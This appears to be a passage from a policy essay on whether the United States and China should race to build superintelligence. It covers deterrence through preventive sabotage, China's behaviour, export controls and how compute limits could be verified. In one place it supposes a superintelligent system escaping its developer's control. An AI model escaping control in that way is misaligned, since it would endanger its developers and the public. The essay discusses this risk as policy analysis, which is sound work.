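In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get AGI first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind such a programme and argue that they count against it. Supporters assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. If both are true, China has to regard an American project as a threat to its existence, and may attack before the project succeeds.

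The United States could avoid that danger only if China did not understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win. But the argument for racing assumes that China understands the stakes, a project that needs so many chips is unlikely to stay secret, and if China has reason to think it could win, an American victory is far from assured. A system able to defeat a superpower's army would also be a mortal danger to its own developer if it escaped control. Even under control, it would give the few people in charge of it more power than a democracy could easily check.

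The danger of war and the reason to race both depend on whether AI would give one state a decisive advantage. James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. If he is right, war is less likely, but there is also less reason to race. Anyone who wants a crash programme has to believe the advantage would be decisive and also explain why China would not respond.

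A supporter could answer that China won't act because its leaders don't believe in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think this is plausible for now, since policymakers tend to dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. That could change quickly if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is also already a likely place for a war to start.

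Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hoped this danger could create stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a system called MAIM, modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which rivals meet any state's bid for AI dominance with "preventive sabotage". The attacks could range from covertly spoiling a training run to destroying data centres. No state would make such a bid, because it would expect to lose the project. Deterrence succeeds only if the threat is so believable that nobody has to carry it out, whereas in Root's equilibrium the sabotage actually happens.

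Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that a threat to attack a rival's AI programme is credible. He argues that neither country could do enough damage without using nuclear weapons, so the other has little reason to believe the threat. Suppose an attack has a 40% chance of stopping the rival's programme and a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, which the attacker counts as a loss of 2,000. If the attacker would lose 100 from the rival's success, the attack prevents an expected loss of 40 but risks an expected loss of 100, so the threat is a bluff. If the attacker would lose 500, the attack prevents an expected loss of 200, and the attacker goes ahead. The threat is therefore credible only when the attacker expects to lose a lot from the rival's success, but that belief also makes war more likely, so the threat is an uncomfortable basis for stability.

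One advantage of MAIM over a treaty is that rivals don't have to trust each other. They still have to know what the other is doing, because a state that mistakes an ordinary commercial training run for a bid for dominance could attack without cause.

### What China does

These models do not establish whether China is racing, and the evidence from its behaviour is mixed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and note that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American-linked actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of such a race. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may be focusing on spreading AI through its economy while the United States focuses on the frontier.

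In 2025, however, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The gap between American and Chinese models is small enough that China could enter a race late and still compete. A government's public restraint is also weak evidence that it isn't racing, because a government racing in secret would talk the same way.

China does restrain its companies, but the security assessments described earlier cover services offered to the public and are partly about political content. A laboratory that trains a powerful model and uses it internally has much less to fear from them. The assessments are therefore evidence that Beijing can stop a developer, but poor evidence that it would do so to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. President Xi Jinping has mentioned that risk in a speech, but a speech commits him to little.

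On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

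The draft is more like the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule than Lutnick's June order, because it restricts transfer of the technology but lets foreigners keep using the product. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft appeared. If the controls take effect as written, they will limit who outside China can have certain systems, but not how fast Chinese laboratories can train. They could even be an early sign of racing, since a country that expects a technology to decide its future has a strong reason to keep it at home.

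American policy is also inconsistent. Washington has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States has not fully committed to a race either. A government that believed a lead of a few months would decide the balance of power would be unlikely to sell its rival the hardware to catch up. The sales weaken the argument that a 30-day review would give up too much of the American lead, because they reduce that lead too.

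This does not establish whether China would match an American slowdown, but it does make certainty that China would race on look unfounded. In the RAND example with a cost of 25, a president who lowered the estimated chance that China would accelerate from near certainty to one in three should switch from racing to restraint. Racing also carries a risk, because China may feel forced to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is doing so.

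### What mutual limits would need

Most of these arguments depend on whether states can verify each other's compliance. Abraham and colleagues found that in every version of their game, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. Even a treaty that serves both sides will fail unless each can see that the other is keeping it.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, which are the conditions under which verification has worked in the past. This was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because the companies that might build superintelligence sell their most capable models to banks and software firms and use the same data centres for both purposes. An inspector could find a very large training run more easily than work out what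 it was for.

A limit on computing power is therefore easier to check than a limit on what that power is used for. Suppose the two countries forbid training runs above 10^27 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A violator with 100,000 chips would need about nine and a half months to exceed the limit. A site that size needs a huge amount of electricity, and few companies can make the chips, so inspectors would have records to compare and time to find the site.

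Better algorithms would make the limit outdated, as they would the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If developers needed only a tenth of the operations, 10,000 chips could do the work in the same nine and a half months without breaking the limit. Rendall and colleagues expect that widely available hardware will be enough in the long run. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would catch more ordinary companies. An agreement on computing power is likely to give the countries years at most, so what they do in that time matters as much as the limit.

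Inspectors would also have to look inside the laboratories, because a company can make a dangerous advance without a record-breaking training run. Neither government will welcome that, since an inspector who can confirm that a model is within the rules may also learn enough to help copy it. Monitoring chips and electricity from outside reveals less, so an agreement would probably have to start there.

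Other countries matter less at first because few have the hardware. As hardware costs fall, an agreement between two governments will cover a smaller share of the danger. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to become harder to sustain as more states become able to compete.

Some measures don't depend on the rival's good faith. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make itself harder to hurt, for example by preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. In the RAND model, this would narrow the gap between A and B. If resilience raised the value of coming second from 20 to 60, the gain from breaking away would fall from 16 to 8, and a cost of 10 would be enough to turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game. Rendall and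 colleagues favour joint safety research, which could help even if all treaty attempts failed, because whoever finished first would know more about keeping control.

Each government would also need the power to bind its own companies. China already has ways to stop a developer. The United States could promise Beijing a limit on the size of training runs, but it would need a new act of Congress to impose that limit on OpenAI or Anthropic.
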